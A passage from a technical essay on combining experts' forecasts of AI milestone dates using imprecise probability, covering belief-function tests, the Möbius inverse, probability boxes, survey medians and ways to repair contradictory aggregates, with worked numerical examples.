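Take an event A with k ≥ 2 outcomes, and form k smaller events by leaving out one outcome at a time. A itself is the only subset of A that is not contained in any of these smaller events, so for these k events the inequality reduces to m(A) ≥ 0. The weight of a single outcome is its lower bound, which is already non-negative. All the weights are therefore non-negative, they sum to L(Ω) = 1, and the empty set gets zero, so they form a mass function. *Belief functions on lattices* credits this equivalence to Shafer, and Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets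 Unsettling Updating*, add that the mass function is unique.

The argument never uses more events than there are outcomes, so on a frame with n periods an analyst can stop at n events. *Extreme lower probabilities* (Quaeghebeur and de Cooman, 2008) also states this result.

### The classes in order

Tables of lower bounds fall into nested classes. Each row below includes all the rows under it.

| Class | Condition | A member that misses the next class |
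|---|---|---|
| Avoids sure loss | At least one distribution satisfies every bound | The higher of Ana's and Ben's beliefs for each event |
| Coherent | Each bound is the smallest probability that those distributions give the event | The envelope of two experts over four periods, below |
| 2-monotone | The inequality holds for every two events | The envelope of three experts over three periods, below |
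| Belief function | The inequality holds for any number of events | Ana's forecast |
| Probability | All the mass is on single outcomes | None |

Ana's and Ben's forecasts show why avoiding sure loss is not enough. A table that takes the higher of their two beliefs for each event avoids sure loss, but its value for 2030–2034 is below the 0.6 that the intersection rule gives. In a coherent table, each belief is already as high as the other entries imply.

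Superadditivity is a simpler condition, which requires the bound on a union of disjoint events to be at least the sum of their bounds. It doesn't guarantee that a function is the lower envelope of some set of distributions, although Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Regions Are Imprecise Highest Density Regions*, write as if it did. A superadditive function can even incur sure loss. For example, a table over three periods that gives 0 to each single period and 0.7 to each pair is superadditive. But each period belongs to two pairs, so the probabilities of the three pairs must add up to 2. The bounds add up to 2.1, so no distribution can satisfy them all.

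Even coherent bounds can't record everything an expert says. Walley (1999) shows this in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* with a football match, and the same numbers work for dates divided into early, middle and late periods. An expert says that early has a probability of at most 1/2, that early is at least as likely as middle, and that middle is at least as likely as late. The tightest bounds on the three probabilities are 1/3 to 1/2, 1/4 to 1/2, and 0 to 1/3. These bounds also allow the distribution (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), in which middle is more likely than early, so they don't preserve the expert's ranking. Kokotajlo's statement that 2028 is his most likely year is also a ranking, and converting his forecast into bounds will lose it.

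### The Möbius test

To test a table, the analyst lists every subset of the frame with its lower bound, then works upwards from the smallest sets. The weight of each set is its bound minus the weights of all the smaller sets inside it. These weights are the Möbius inverse of the table. If no weight is negative, the table is a belief function and also belongs to all the broader classes.

improb's *Lower Probabilities*, the documentation of a software package for these calculations, has an example that needs only one expert. With periods in place of its letters, she makes four statements:

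- at least 10% for 2031–2040
- at least 20% for arrival by 2040
- at least 20% for 2031–2060
- at least 20% for arrival by 2060

For events the expert didn't mention, the analyst uses the smallest probability that her statements allow. The period 2031–2040 gets a weight of 0.1. Arrival by 2040 gets 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and so does 2031–2060. These three sets lie inside "by 2060" and their weights sum to 0.3, but the lower bound for "by 2060" is only 0.2, so its weight is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1.

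The expert's four statements are consistent, because she could satisfy them all by putting 20% on 2031–2040 and 80% on later or never. Her bounds are also coherent, but they are neither a belief function nor 2-monotone. If she raised the last figure to 30%, the negative weight would disappear.

A table with a negative weight is not a belief function, but the negative weight doesn't show which broader class the table belongs to. *2-monotone outer approximations of coherent lower probabilities* (Montes, Miranda and Vicig, 2018) gives a test for 2-monotonicity that uses the same weights. A table passes if no single outcome has a negative weight and if, for every event and every pair of outcomes in it, the weights of the event's subsets that contain both outcomes add up to at least zero.

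Testing coherence requires linear programming. For each event, the analyst finds the lowest probability among all distributions that satisfy every bound in the table. The table is coherent if each of these minimums equals the event's stated bound. If no distribution satisfies every bound, the table incurs sure loss. A lower envelope of actual distributions is coherent by construction, so it doesn't need this test.

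Sure loss is easy to find by hand in small cases. Quaeghebeur and de Cooman describe a finite list of checks based on earlier work by Walley. The analyst gives some events positive weights so that, for every outcome, the weights of the events containing it sum to one. The weighted sum of the bounds must not exceed one. For the table with 0.7 on each pair of periods, a weight of 1/2 on each pair gives 1.05, so the table fails the check.

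### What the test costs

Each extra period doubles the number of subsets. Four periods have 16 subsets, ten have 1,024 and twenty have more than a million. Single years from 2027 to 2060, plus "later or never", give 35 outcomes and about 34 billion subsets. The number of experts hardly matters, because it affects only the time needed to fill in the bounds.

Checking 2-monotonicity on a frame of n outcomes takes 2^(n−2) · n(n − 1)/2 sums, which is 24 for four outcomes, 11,520 for ten, and about 50 million for twenty. Vu, Destercke and Pichon (2026), in *Upper Entropy for 2-Monotone Lower Probabilities*, treat listing all 2^n values as intractable and compute individual values only when they need them. Each value is fast to compute for a belief function with mass on a limited number of sets. An average of Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's forecasts has mass on four sets, however finely the analyst divides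 the years.

Merging periods reduces the computation the test needs, but a table that fails on four periods may pass when they are merged into three. A belief function is still a belief function after merging, because the coarser table contains only some of the original events.

Rounding is also a practical problem, because the frame's weight is calculated by adding and subtracting the bounds of every other event. If a published table gives probabilities to the nearest percentage point, each bound may be off by 0.005. In the worst case, the frame's weight is then off by 0.07 with four periods and by 0.31 with six. A small negative weight in such a table may be only a rounding error, so the analyst should check the unrounded answers if she can get them.

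### Three experts over three periods

The periods are arrival by 2035, arrival from 2036 to 2050, and later or never. Three invented experts each rule out a different period and divide their probability equally between the other two:

- (0.5, 0.5, 0)
- (0.5, 0, 0.5)
- (0, 0.5, 0.5)

Every period has one expert who gives it no chance, so the envelope's lower bound is 0 for each single period. The lower bound is 0.5 for each pair of periods. The weights are therefore 0 for each period, 0.5 for each pair, and 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5 for the frame.

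The envelope is still 2-monotone. The union of two different pairs of periods is the frame and their intersection is a single period, so the inequality holds because 1 + 0 ≥ 0.5 + 0.5. It fails only when applied to all three pairs at once, where it would require 1 ≥ 1.5. The single periods have zero mass, so each pair needs a mass of 0.5. The three pairs would therefore need 1.5 in total, but the total mass is only 1.

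The bounds are sound. Every expert does put the probability of arrival by 2050 at 0.5 or higher. But the analyst can't interpret the table as evidence that supports different sets to different degrees, and she can't use it in Dempster's rule. Wagner (2013), in *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization*, remarks that nobody would claim that every lower probability is a belief function. A negative weight is inconvenient, but it isn't an error if the analyst reads L as a lower bound on probability.

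With ordinary probabilities and three periods, this failure requires at least three experts. The lower bound on a pair of periods is one minus the highest probability that any expert gives to the remaining period. Substituting this into the Möbius inverse, the weight of the frame is the sum of the highest probabilities for each period, plus the sum of the lowest, minus 2. With two experts, the highest and lowest probabilities for each period are the two experts' own probabilities, which sum to 2 across all periods, so the weight is always zero.

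### Two experts over four periods

Two experts are enough when there are four periods. Periods 1 to 4 stand for arrival by 2030, from 2031 to 2040, from 2041 to 2060, and later or never. One invented expert expects a medium wait and gives the periods probabilities (0.15, 0.35, 0.35, 0.15). The other, also invented, thinks that current methods will either succeed soon or stall for decades, and gives (0.35, 0.15, 0.15, 0.35). Both give arrival by 2040 a probability of 0.5.

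| Events | Lower bound | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Each single period | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 4} and {3, 4} | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| {1, 4} and {2, 3} | 0.3 | 0 |
| Each set of three periods | 0.65 | −0.2 |
| The frame | 1 | 0.4 |

The table is coherent because it is the envelope of two distributions, but it is not 2-monotone. The lower bounds of {1, 2} and {1, 3} add up to 1, while those of their union and intersection add up to 0.65 + 0.15 = 0.8. In a 2-monotone table, the second sum would be at least as large as the first.

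For each expert separately, the two sides are equal: 0.85 + 0.15 = 1 for the first and 0.65 + 0.35 = 1 for the second. The shortfall arises because the minimum for the union comes from the second expert and the minimum for the intersection comes from the first.

In this example, every violation involves an event with a gap in it, such as "by 2030 or from 2041 to 2060". An analyst who checked only unbroken runs of periods would find no violations. She would also find none if she first merged the last two periods, because merging them turns the envelope into a belief function.

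The failure matters when the analyst calculates expected values. Suppose a contract pays 2 million if the milestone arrives by 2030, 1 million if it arrives from 2031 to 2060, and nothing otherwise. Both experts value it at 1 million. The usual shortcut for lower probabilities, the Choquet integral, adds the lower probability of receiving at least 1 million to the lower probability of receiving 2 million, which gives 0.65 + 0.15 = 0.8 million. The same sum with upper probabilities gives 1.2 million. The shortcut therefore gives a range 0.4 million wide, even though the experts agree on the value. Walley makes this point with coin tosses and notes that the integral gives coherent results only for 2-monotone bounds.

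Walley writes that most of the coherent lower probabilities he has met in applications are not 2-monotone. Chrisman (2013), in *Propagation of 2-Monotone Lower Probabilities on an Undirected Graph*, says that most applications use only 2-monotone models, because 2-monotonicity is the weakest property that readily allows simple formulas. The two statements are compatible, since modellers can choose a convenient class in advance. An analyst who takes the envelope of a panel's forecasts can't choose whether the result is 2-monotone, so Walley's experience is probably the better guide for her.

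### Medians as lower bounds

Surveys usually report medians, and it may seem cautious to treat a median as a lower bound that half the panel would support. With three periods and three invented experts, this can go wrong:

| | By 2035 | 2036–2050 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Expert 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Expert 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Median | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

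The medians sum to 1.2, so as lower bounds they incur sure loss. Each expert's own forecast is a perfectly good probability distribution.

Taking medians for pairs of periods as well doesn't help. Each pair has a median of 0.6, but the medians of its two periods add up to 0.8, so the Möbius inverse gives each pair a weight of −0.2.

When the experts give ordinary probabilities, the median probability of an event and the median probability of its complement always add up to one, so the table has a single number for each event instead of an interval. Corsato and colleagues prove that such a table avoids sure loss only if it is a probability distribution. Medians taken event by event rarely form one. Medians of cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of arrival by 2035 and by 2050, avoid the problem because they can't fall as the date gets later.

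The same medians also determine whether the panel's envelope is a belief function. With three experts and three periods, all the probabilities sum to 3, so the highest and lowest in each period, added across the periods, total 3 minus the sum of the medians. The weight of the frame in the envelope is therefore 1 minus the sum of the medians. This weight is −0.2 here, and it was −0.5 for the experts who each ruled out a period, whose medians are 0.5 each. For a panel of this size, the envelope has a negative weight if and only if the medians incur sure loss.

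### How many outcomes a failure needs

A range of probabilities on a yes/no question converts directly into three masses, as the earlier forecast of 20% to 40% by 2035 did. Only the weight on the frame could be negative, and only if the lower bounds for yes and no add up to more than 1, which means the bounds incur sure loss. Any yes/no bounds that avoid sure loss are therefore already a belief function. Lohn's question about catastrophe has two outcomes, so he could take the envelope of any number of experts' forecasts without getting a negative weight.

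With three outcomes, coherent bounds are always 2-monotone, as both Walley and *Weakly Consistent Extensions of Lower Previsions* (2018) state, but they are not always a belief function. The 2-monotonicity inequality holds for events A and B whenever a single admissible distribution attains the lowest probability for both their union and their intersection. Those two minima then have the same sum as that distribution's probabilities of A and B, neither of which can be below its lower bound.

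If A and B are disjoint, every distribution gives their intersection probability zero, so a distribution that minimizes the probability of the union also minimizes that of the intersection, and the inequality holds. If A and B together cover the frame, every distribution gives their union probability one, and the same reasoning applies with union and intersection swapped. If one event contains the other, the two sides are equal. A violation therefore needs at least four outcomes: one in both events, one only in A, one only in B, and one in neither. In the example with two experts, these are periods 1, 2, 3 and 4, in that order.

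### What each pooling rule guarantees

A weighted average of tables that avoid sure loss also avoids sure loss. The same holds for coherent tables and for those at each level of monotonicity, because each of these classes is convex, as Quaeghebeur and de Cooman point out. Cuzzolin proves the 2-monotone case separately.

Wagner notes that Dempster's rule applies only to belief functions and always produces a belief function. This affects the grouping method described under that rule, in which the analyst averages the forecasts of experts who share evidence and then combines the groups. The averages are belief functions, so she can always combine them with Dempster's rule. If she took the lower envelope within each group instead, she might get negative weights and be unable to apply the rule.

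Intersection can fail to preserve 2-monotonicity even when every expert supplies a belief function. Suppose one expert knows only that milestone A has an even chance of arriving by 2035, and another knows only the same about milestone B. The frame has four outcomes: both arrive, only A, only B, or neither. Each expert assigns mass 0.5 to the set of two outcomes in which their own milestone arrives and 0.5 to the set of the other two.

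The distributions that satisfy both forecasts allow any dependence between the milestones. At one extreme, either both arrive or neither does, (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5), and at the other, exactly one arrives, (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). The lower bounds are 0.5 for at least one arrival and 0 for both, which add up to 0.5, while the lower bounds for the separate milestones add up to 1. Walley's version uses two tosses of a fair coin that may influence each other. The two experts' forecasts over four periods are milder cases because they are 70:30 mixtures of these extremes.

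The table assumes that every expert supplies a belief function. For the envelope and the intersection, the last column applies to frames with at least four outcomes.

| Pooling rule | Class the result always reaches | Class it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Belief function | Probability |
| Dempster's rule, unless the conflict is total | Belief function | Probability |
| Yager's, Dubois and Prade's, and disjunctive rules | Belief function | Probability |
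| Unnormalised and cautious rules | None if the experts conflict, because L(Ω) falls below 1 | Belief function |
| Envelope | Coherent | 2-monotone |
| Intersection, if not empty, with recalculated bounds | Coherent | 2-monotone |
| Highest belief for each event | None | Avoids sure loss |
| Median for each event | None | Avoids sure loss |

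## Pooling the experts' cumulative curves into a probability box

In the example with two experts over four periods, every violation involved an event with a gap in it, such as arrival either by 2030 or from 2041 to 2060. Planners rarely ask about such events and usually want to know whether a milestone will have arrived by a certain year. These events are nested, because a milestone that has arrived by 2035 has also arrived by 2050. An analyst who places bounds only on "arrived by year t" can always extend them to a belief function, even when the full envelope of the same forecasts has negative weights.

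To pool the forecasts, the analyst draws each expert's cumulative curve, which gives the probability of arrival by each date, and records the lowest and highest values at every date. If an expert gives a belief and a plausibility instead of a single probability, the analyst uses the lowest belief and the highest plausibility. The resulting lower curve, F⁻(t), and upper curve, F⁺(t), form a probability box, or p-box. Neither curve may fall as t increases, F⁻(t) may never exceed F⁺(t), and both must equal 1 at the last outcome, "later or never". The credal set of the box contains every distribution whose cumulative curve lies between the two.

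*Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, describes how to turn such a box into masses. *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations* (Destercke, Dubois and Chojnacki, 2008) proves that on a finite frame the box and the resulting belief function have the same credal set, and that this holds for bounds on any nested family of events. *Probability boxes on totally preordered spaces for multivariate modelling* (Troffaes and Destercke, 2011) extends the result to continuous timelines.

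### Slicing the box

The algorithm cuts the box into horizontal slices and reads a range of dates off each one:

1. List all the values that the two curves take, together with 0, in increasing order and without repeats.
2. Cut the box horizontally at these values. The height of each slice is its mass.
3. Find the first period in which the upper curve reaches the top of the slice. The range starts there.
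4. Find the first period in which the lower curve reaches the top of the slice. The range ends there.
5. If two slices have the same range, add their masses.

The two experts gave the four periods probabilities of (0.15, 0.35, 0.35, 0.15) and (0.35, 0.15, 0.15, 0.35). Their cumulative probabilities are 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 and 1 for the first expert and 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 1 for the second. The lower curve is therefore 0.15, 0.5, 0.65 and 1, and the upper curve is 0.35, 0.5, 0.85 and 1.

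| Slice | Range of dates | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 | By 2030 | 0.15 |
| 0.15 to 0.35 | By 2040 | 0.2 |
| 0.35 to 0.5 | 2031–2040 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 to 0.65 | 2041–2060 | 0.15 |
| 0.65 to 0.85 | After 2040 or never | 0.2 |
| 0.85 to 1 | After 2060 or never | 0.15 |

Each single period has a mass of 0.15, and the first pair and the last pair of periods have 0.2 each. The envelope of the same two forecasts had a weight of −0.2 on every set of three periods.

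The box is also much smaller than a full table of bounds. With n outcomes, it needs 2n − 2 numbers, and slicing it produces at most 2n − 1 ranges. For single years from 2027 to 2060 plus "later or never", that is 68 numbers and at most 69 ranges, while a full table has about 34 billion entries.

If the curves are smooth, Ferson and colleagues suggest cutting the box into 100 thin slices with a mass of 0.01 each. The analyst then rounds outwards, starting each range where the upper curve reaches the bottom of the slice and ending it where the lower curve reaches the top. This makes the ranges slightly too wide, so the approximation is never tighter than the box.

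### Why the slices match the curves

One way to understand the slices is to draw a level between 0 and 1 at random. Every curve inside the box reaches that level no earlier than the upper curve and no later than the lower curve, so the draw produces a range of possible dates. *Combining statistical and subjective evidence* (Denœux, 2012) defines belief functions on a continuous line in the same way, with a random draw that determines both ends of an interval.

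The masses are heights, so none of them can be negative. It remains to show that their beliefs equal the lowest probabilities that the box allows. For an unbroken run of periods from i to j, the box gives:

lowest probability = max(0, F⁻(j) − F⁺(i − 1))

highest probability = F⁺(j) − F⁻(i − 1)

Both curves count as 0 before the first period. The first formula holds because any curve in the box is at least F⁻(j) at the end of the run and at most F⁺(i − 1) just before the run starts. One curve attains the minimum by following the upper bound until the run starts, then staying flat until it meets the lower bound, which it follows from there. The slices whose ranges lie entirely inside the run are those above F⁺(i − 1) and below F⁻(j), so their total mass equals this minimum.

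If an event consists of several separate runs, a single curve can give each run its lowest probability by climbing back to the upper bound between runs. The lowest probabilities of the runs therefore add up, and so do the masses of the slices inside them. Every event on a finite frame is either one run or several separate runs, so the slices and the two curves give the same bounds for every event.

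The argument depends on the nesting. Each of the two curves can be the cumulative curve of a distribution, and a third curve can switch between them at any date. Such switching is not guaranteed for bounds on arbitrary overlapping events, which is why the envelope of the two experts could fail the axioms.

### The middle half of the 2023 survey

Adamczewski combined the 2023 survey's answers about high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour, giving the two questions equal weight. He fitted a curve through each respondent's three points and reported the middle half of the curves at every date, from the 25th to the 75th percentile. This band runs from 1% to 60% for arrival by 2048, and from 25% to 100% for arrival by 2103. Treating its edges as a p-box over three periods gives four slices:

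| Slice | Range of dates | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | By 2048 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 to 0.25 | By 2103 | 0.24 |
| 0.25 to 0.6 | Whole frame | 0.35 |
| 0.6 to 1 | After 2048 or never | 0.4 |

Arrival from 2049 to 2103 has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.99. Arrival after 2103 or never has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.75.

The 0.35 on the whole frame reflects both disagreement between respondents and the effect of wording, since the band mixes two questions and two framings that produce very different answers. None of it comes from a single respondent leaving the probability open, because every fitted curve gives a precise probability at each date. Adamczewski acknowledges that one might prefer to call expert opinion unstable rather than divided.

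The band is not an envelope, because at each date a quarter of the experts fall below it and a quarter above it. A planner would therefore be mistaken to read 0.01 as a minimum that the whole panel supports. The experts inside the band in 2048 may also differ from those inside it in 2103, so fewer than half may stay within it at both dates.

However, a full envelope would support almost no conclusions. In Adamczewski's plots, a band that contains 95% of the curves covers nearly the whole chart. He chose 50% because it was the widest band he found visually informative. That is a sensible reason for drawing a chart this way, but it doesn't justify a bound on a probability. Anyone who calculates with these masses should therefore state the share of experts they omit and try other shares.

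The analyst can also avoid fitted curves by slicing the raw answers. For high-level machine intelligence in the fixed-probabilities framing, the middle 70% of respondents put the 10% date between 2 and 20 years away, the 50% date between 7 and 50, and the 90% date between 15 and 100. The survey has in effect already cut the box at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and rounding outwards gives these masses:

- 0.1 on the first 20 years
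- 0.4 on years 2 to 50
- 0.4 on years 7 to 100
- 0.1 on every date after year 15, including "never"

Arrival within 20 years then has a belief of 0.1 and a plausibility of 1. For the respondents who instead gave probabilities for fixed years, the probabilities of the same event range from 0.04 to 0.75, again for the middle 70%. The medians of the two framings, 0.5 and 0.3, contradicted each other, but these ranges overlap widely. Disagreement within each group is much larger than the gap between the groups. The framing effect still matters, because it shifts both ends of the range.

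### What the box leaves out

For questions of the form "by year t", the box gives the same bounds as the envelope. Troffaes and Destercke show that it is also the tightest p-box that adds no information beyond the original forecasts. For other events, its bounds can be much wider than the envelope's.

In the example with two experts and four periods, both experts give a probability of 0.5 to arrival in either the first or the third period, but the box gives a range from 0.3 to 0.7. The lower end comes from the distribution (0.15, 0.35, 0.15, 0.35), whose cumulative curve follows the first expert's until 2040 and the second expert's afterwards. This distribution is neither expert's own nor any average of the two, but its curve stays inside the box.

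The hybrid also affects expected values. Both experts value the contract described earlier at 1 million, but its expected value under the hybrid distribution is 0.8 million. Troffaes and Destercke prove that the Choquet integral gives the exact range of expected values for a p-box, so the range of 0.8 to 1.2 million is now correct for the credal set, though it still extends beyond the 1 million that both experts gave.

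The loss is larger for the three experts who each ruled out one of three periods. Slicing their box puts 0.5 on arrival by 2050 and 0.5 on arrival after 2035 or never. This removes the negative weight, but the middle period, 2036–2050, lies in both ranges, so its plausibility is 1. The box therefore allows a probability of 1 that the milestone arrives in those years, although no expert gives them a probability above 0.5.

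Even for an unbroken run of dates, the box's lower bound can drop to zero if the run doesn't start at the beginning of the timeline. In an example adapted from Troffaes and Destercke, one expert spreads arrival evenly over the next 100 years, and another spreads it evenly over years 50 to 100. They give the decade from year 50 to year 60 probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, so the envelope's lower bound is 0.1. In the box, the lower curve is at 0.2 in year 60 and the upper curve is at 0.5 in year 50, so the lower bound is max(0, 0.2 − 0.5) = 0.

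Suppose a government is planning a five-year budget and wants the probability that the milestone arrives within that period. It should use the envelope for that period, which requires only the lowest and highest probabilities that any expert assigns to arrival within it. The probability box is better suited to choosing a deadline.

### Ranges from a single expert

A p-box can discard information even when there is only one expert. Ana puts 0.8 on 2028–2034 and 0.2 on the whole frame. Her cumulative probability is therefore between 0 and 0.2 for arrival before 2028, and between 0.8 and 1 for arrival by the end of 2034. Slicing the p-box assigns 0.2 to arrival by the end of 2034, 0.6 to 2028–2034, and 0.2 to arrival from 2028 onwards or never. Her belief in 2028–2034 falls from 0.8 to 0.6 because the p-box allows a probability of 0.2 before that range and another 0.2 after it at the same time.

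The box is also the same for simple support and for the reading with an undivided remainder, because both produce the same two curves. If the analyst keeps only the cumulative bounds, she therefore loses part of what she learned by asking an expert what "80% confident" means.

Ferson and colleagues give an example in which both mass functions use unbroken ranges. In terms of dates, the first might put 0.5 on 2030–2040 and 0.5 on 2035–2045, while the second puts 0.5 on 2030–2045 and 0.5 on 2035–2040. Both produce the same box, and slicing that box returns the first mass function. The second gives 2035–2040 a belief of 0.5, which falls to zero after slicing.

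They nevertheless conjecture that p-boxes and mass functions on ranges are essentially equivalent for risk analysis. That seems reasonable when we only need to know whether a quantity crosses a threshold. It is less convincing for AI milestones, because experts often name a window and planners may ask about that same window.

One remedy is a different nested family. Destercke and colleagues note that ordinary p-boxes are poor at describing the probability that a value stays close to a reference point. In their generalised version, the nested events can spread outwards from such a point. If Ana's family consists of 2028–2034 and the whole frame, slicing returns exactly 0.8 and 0.2. But the analyst must use the same family for the whole panel, and no nested family contains Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's ranges, because they are not nested in one another.

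A nested family can also describe two milestones together. Suppose the probability of arrival by 2040 is between 0.5 and 0.7 for milestone A and between 0.6 and 0.9 for milestone B. The events "both have arrived by year t" are nested, and Troffaes and Destercke give bounds for them that hold under any dependence between the milestones. The lower bound is max(0, 0.5 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.1, and the upper bound is min(0.7, 0.9) = 0.7. If the milestones were independent, multiplying the bounds would narrow the range to between 0.30 and 0.63. Progress on one AI milestone probably makes progress on another more likely, so the wider range is safer unless the experts have also forecast the milestones jointly.

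### Medians of cumulative curves

The order of dates also solves the problem with medians. For the three experts whose period-by-period medians incurred sure loss, the medians of the cumulative probabilities are:

| | By 2035 | By 2050 | Later or never included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Expert 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Median | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

Subtracting consecutive medians gives the distribution (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), which sums to one. This method always gives a valid distribution, because the median of the experts' cumulative probabilities can't fall as the date gets later. The same is true of every other percentile, so the 25th and 75th percentiles of any panel's curves form a valid p-box, and therefore a belief function, without any adjustment.

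The median can avoid sure loss and still summarize the experts' forecasts poorly. It gives 2036–2050 a probability of 0.2, while the experts give it 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The pooled probability of each period is the difference between two cumulative medians, which may come from different experts.

Adamczewski uses medians partly because they seem to give the same curve whether one pools the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability. He suspects this is a theorem but has no proof. For an odd number of experts, the proof is short. The median probability for year t is at least p exactly when more than half of the experts' curves have reached p by that year. This is also exactly when the median date for p is no later than t.

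With an even number of experts, the usual median averages the two middle answers, so taking the median probability at each date can give a different curve from taking the median date at each probability. If one expert is certain of 2030 and another is certain of 2050, the median probability is 0.5 from 2030 until 2050, but the median date is 2040 for every probability, which makes arrival in 2040 look certain. In a survey with hundreds of respondents, the two middle answers are usually close, so the difference should be small.

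More seriously, the median curve hides disagreement. Adamczewski's median for the combined survey questions is 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103, which gives a probability of 0.6 to the years from 2049 to 2103. The middle-half band allows any probability from 0 to 0.99 for the same years. For full automation of labour by 2080 or 2100, he finds one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. When a panel is split like that, a few extra respondents can move the median a long way, and the curve alone doesn't show this.

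## Repairing an aggregate that fails the axioms

A probability box never has negative weights, but its bounds on a window of years can be much wider than the envelope's. An analyst who needs such windows, or whose experts contradict each other, has to work with a table of lower bounds on all events and repair it if it fails a test. The repair depends on the failure:

1. If no probability distribution satisfies the bounds, at least one of them has to give way.
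2. If some distribution satisfies them but a bound is lower than the others imply, the analyst raises it.
3. If every bound is already tight but some weights are negative, she can use the table as it is, or lower some bounds until no weight is negative.

She should work through these in order, because she can't tighten the table until some distribution fits it, and a loose table may have negative weights that disappear once she tightens it.

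### When no distribution fits

Sometimes the pooling rule creates the contradiction, as it did with the period-by-period medians. The analyst should then pool the original forecasts with a different rule.

Ana's and Chloe's forecasts contradict each other. The linear program that detects a sure loss also finds bets that produce it, and those bets involve Ana's and Chloe's ranges but not Ben's, so the analyst knows whose forecasts to reread. The experts may have used different definitions of the milestone, one statement may be out of date, or someone may have miscopied a year. If the contradiction remains after these checks, she can discount the experts, widen their forecasts, pool within groups that agree, or assign each expert a degree of trust.

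Discounting the experts by a common reliability r lowers each one's 0.8 to 0.8r. Ana's and Chloe's ranges don't overlap, so both forecasts can hold only if 2 × 0.8r is at most 1, or r is at most 0.625. At r = 0.625, the mildest discount that works, each of the two ranges needs a probability of at least 0.5, which leaves nothing for any other date. The intersection then gives arrival by 2034 a probability of exactly 0.5 and makes arrival by 2080 certain, although each expert originally allowed a 20% chance that the milestone would come later or never.

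With r = 0.5, the bounds for 2034 are 0.4 and 0.6, and arrival by 2080 has a probability of at least 0.8. The gap between the bounds thus depends on how far r is below the threshold. This is a practical reason for Shafer's requirement that the analyst assess reliability before seeing the experts' forecasts.

**Widening.** *Distortions of imprecise probabilities* (Nieto-Barba, Montes and Miranda, 2024) studies ways to make a credal set less precise. One uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the analyst admits every distribution within a distance δ of the original set, each lower bound except the whole frame's falls by δ, or to zero if it was smaller than δ. Ana and Chloe become compatible at δ = 0.3, again with exactly 0.5 on each range. This method reduces small bounds more than discounting does, lowering a bound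 of 0.2 to zero, while discounting at 0.625 leaves 0.125.

Lengthening the ranges is worse. Suppose the analyst ends Ana's range three years later and starts Chloe's three years earlier, so that they meet in 2037. Each expert still gives 0.8 to her range, so the intersection puts at least 0.6 on 2037, a year neither of them named. Arrival by 2034, to which Ana gave at least 0.8, now has a probability of at most 0.2. An analyst who wants to lengthen a range should ask the expert for a new one.

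**Consistent groups.** The analyst can also keep the forecasts unchanged and look for the largest groups of experts whose bounds are compatible. In this example, the groups are Ana with Ben and Ben with Chloe. She intersects the forecasts within each group and then takes the envelope of the groups. The bounds for 2034 are still 0 and 1, because the first group gives at least 0.8 and the second at most 0.2. But both groups include Ben, so both give arrival by 2045 a probability of at least 0.8, whereas the plain envelope of the three experts gives a lower bound of 0.

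This method requires no reliability figures, but a lone dissenter can have as much influence as under the plain envelope, because she can form a group of her own, as Chloe does on the panel with 99 experts like Ana. A small change in one expert's bounds can also change the result greatly. Suppose one expert says that arrival by 2034 has a probability of at least 0.5 and another says at most 0.5. They are compatible, and the pooled probability is exactly 0.5. If the first expert changes her bound to 0.51, each expert becomes a separate group and the pooled range is 0 to 1. Troffaes (2006), in *Generalising the conjunction rule for aggregating conflicting expert opinions*, objects for this reason to a similar rule, which uses the intersection when it exists and the envelope otherwise.

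### Troffaes's second-order model

Troffaes avoids the jump by giving each expert a degree of trust. He imagines a representative expert whose bounds the analyst would adopt if she knew them. The lower trust in Ana is the lowest probability the analyst assigns to the representative's bounds being at least as tight as Ana's for every event. The analyst may also set an upper trust.

The calculation uses every compatible group J, including the empty group, which stands for knowing nothing. L_J(A) is the lower bound that the group's intersection gives to event A. The analyst assigns non-negative weights α_J to the groups and looks for the assignment that gives the smallest value:

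pooled lower bound of A = min Σ α_J · L_J(A)

The weights must sum to one. For each expert, the weights of the groups whose bounds imply that expert's bounds must add up to at least the lower trust and, if there is an upper trust, at most the upper trust. Maximising the same sum with upper probabilities gives the pooled upper bound.

Suppose the analyst's lower trust is 0.4 in Ana, 0.8 in Ben and 0.4 in Chloe, with no upper limits. These sum to 1.6, which is allowed because Ben can share a group with either of the others. Groups containing Ana must have a total weight of at least 0.4 and assign at least 0.8 to arrival by 2034, so the pooled lower bound is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The trust in Chloe limits the upper bound to 0.68 in the same way.

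| Repair | By the end of 2034 | By the end of 2045 | By the end of 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount to 0.625, then intersect | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 |
| Discount to 0.5, then intersect | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Lengthen ranges to meet in 2037, then intersect | 0 to 0.2 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Consistent groups | 0 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Troffaes, with trust of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.32 to 0.68 | 0.64 to 1 | 0.64 to 1 |

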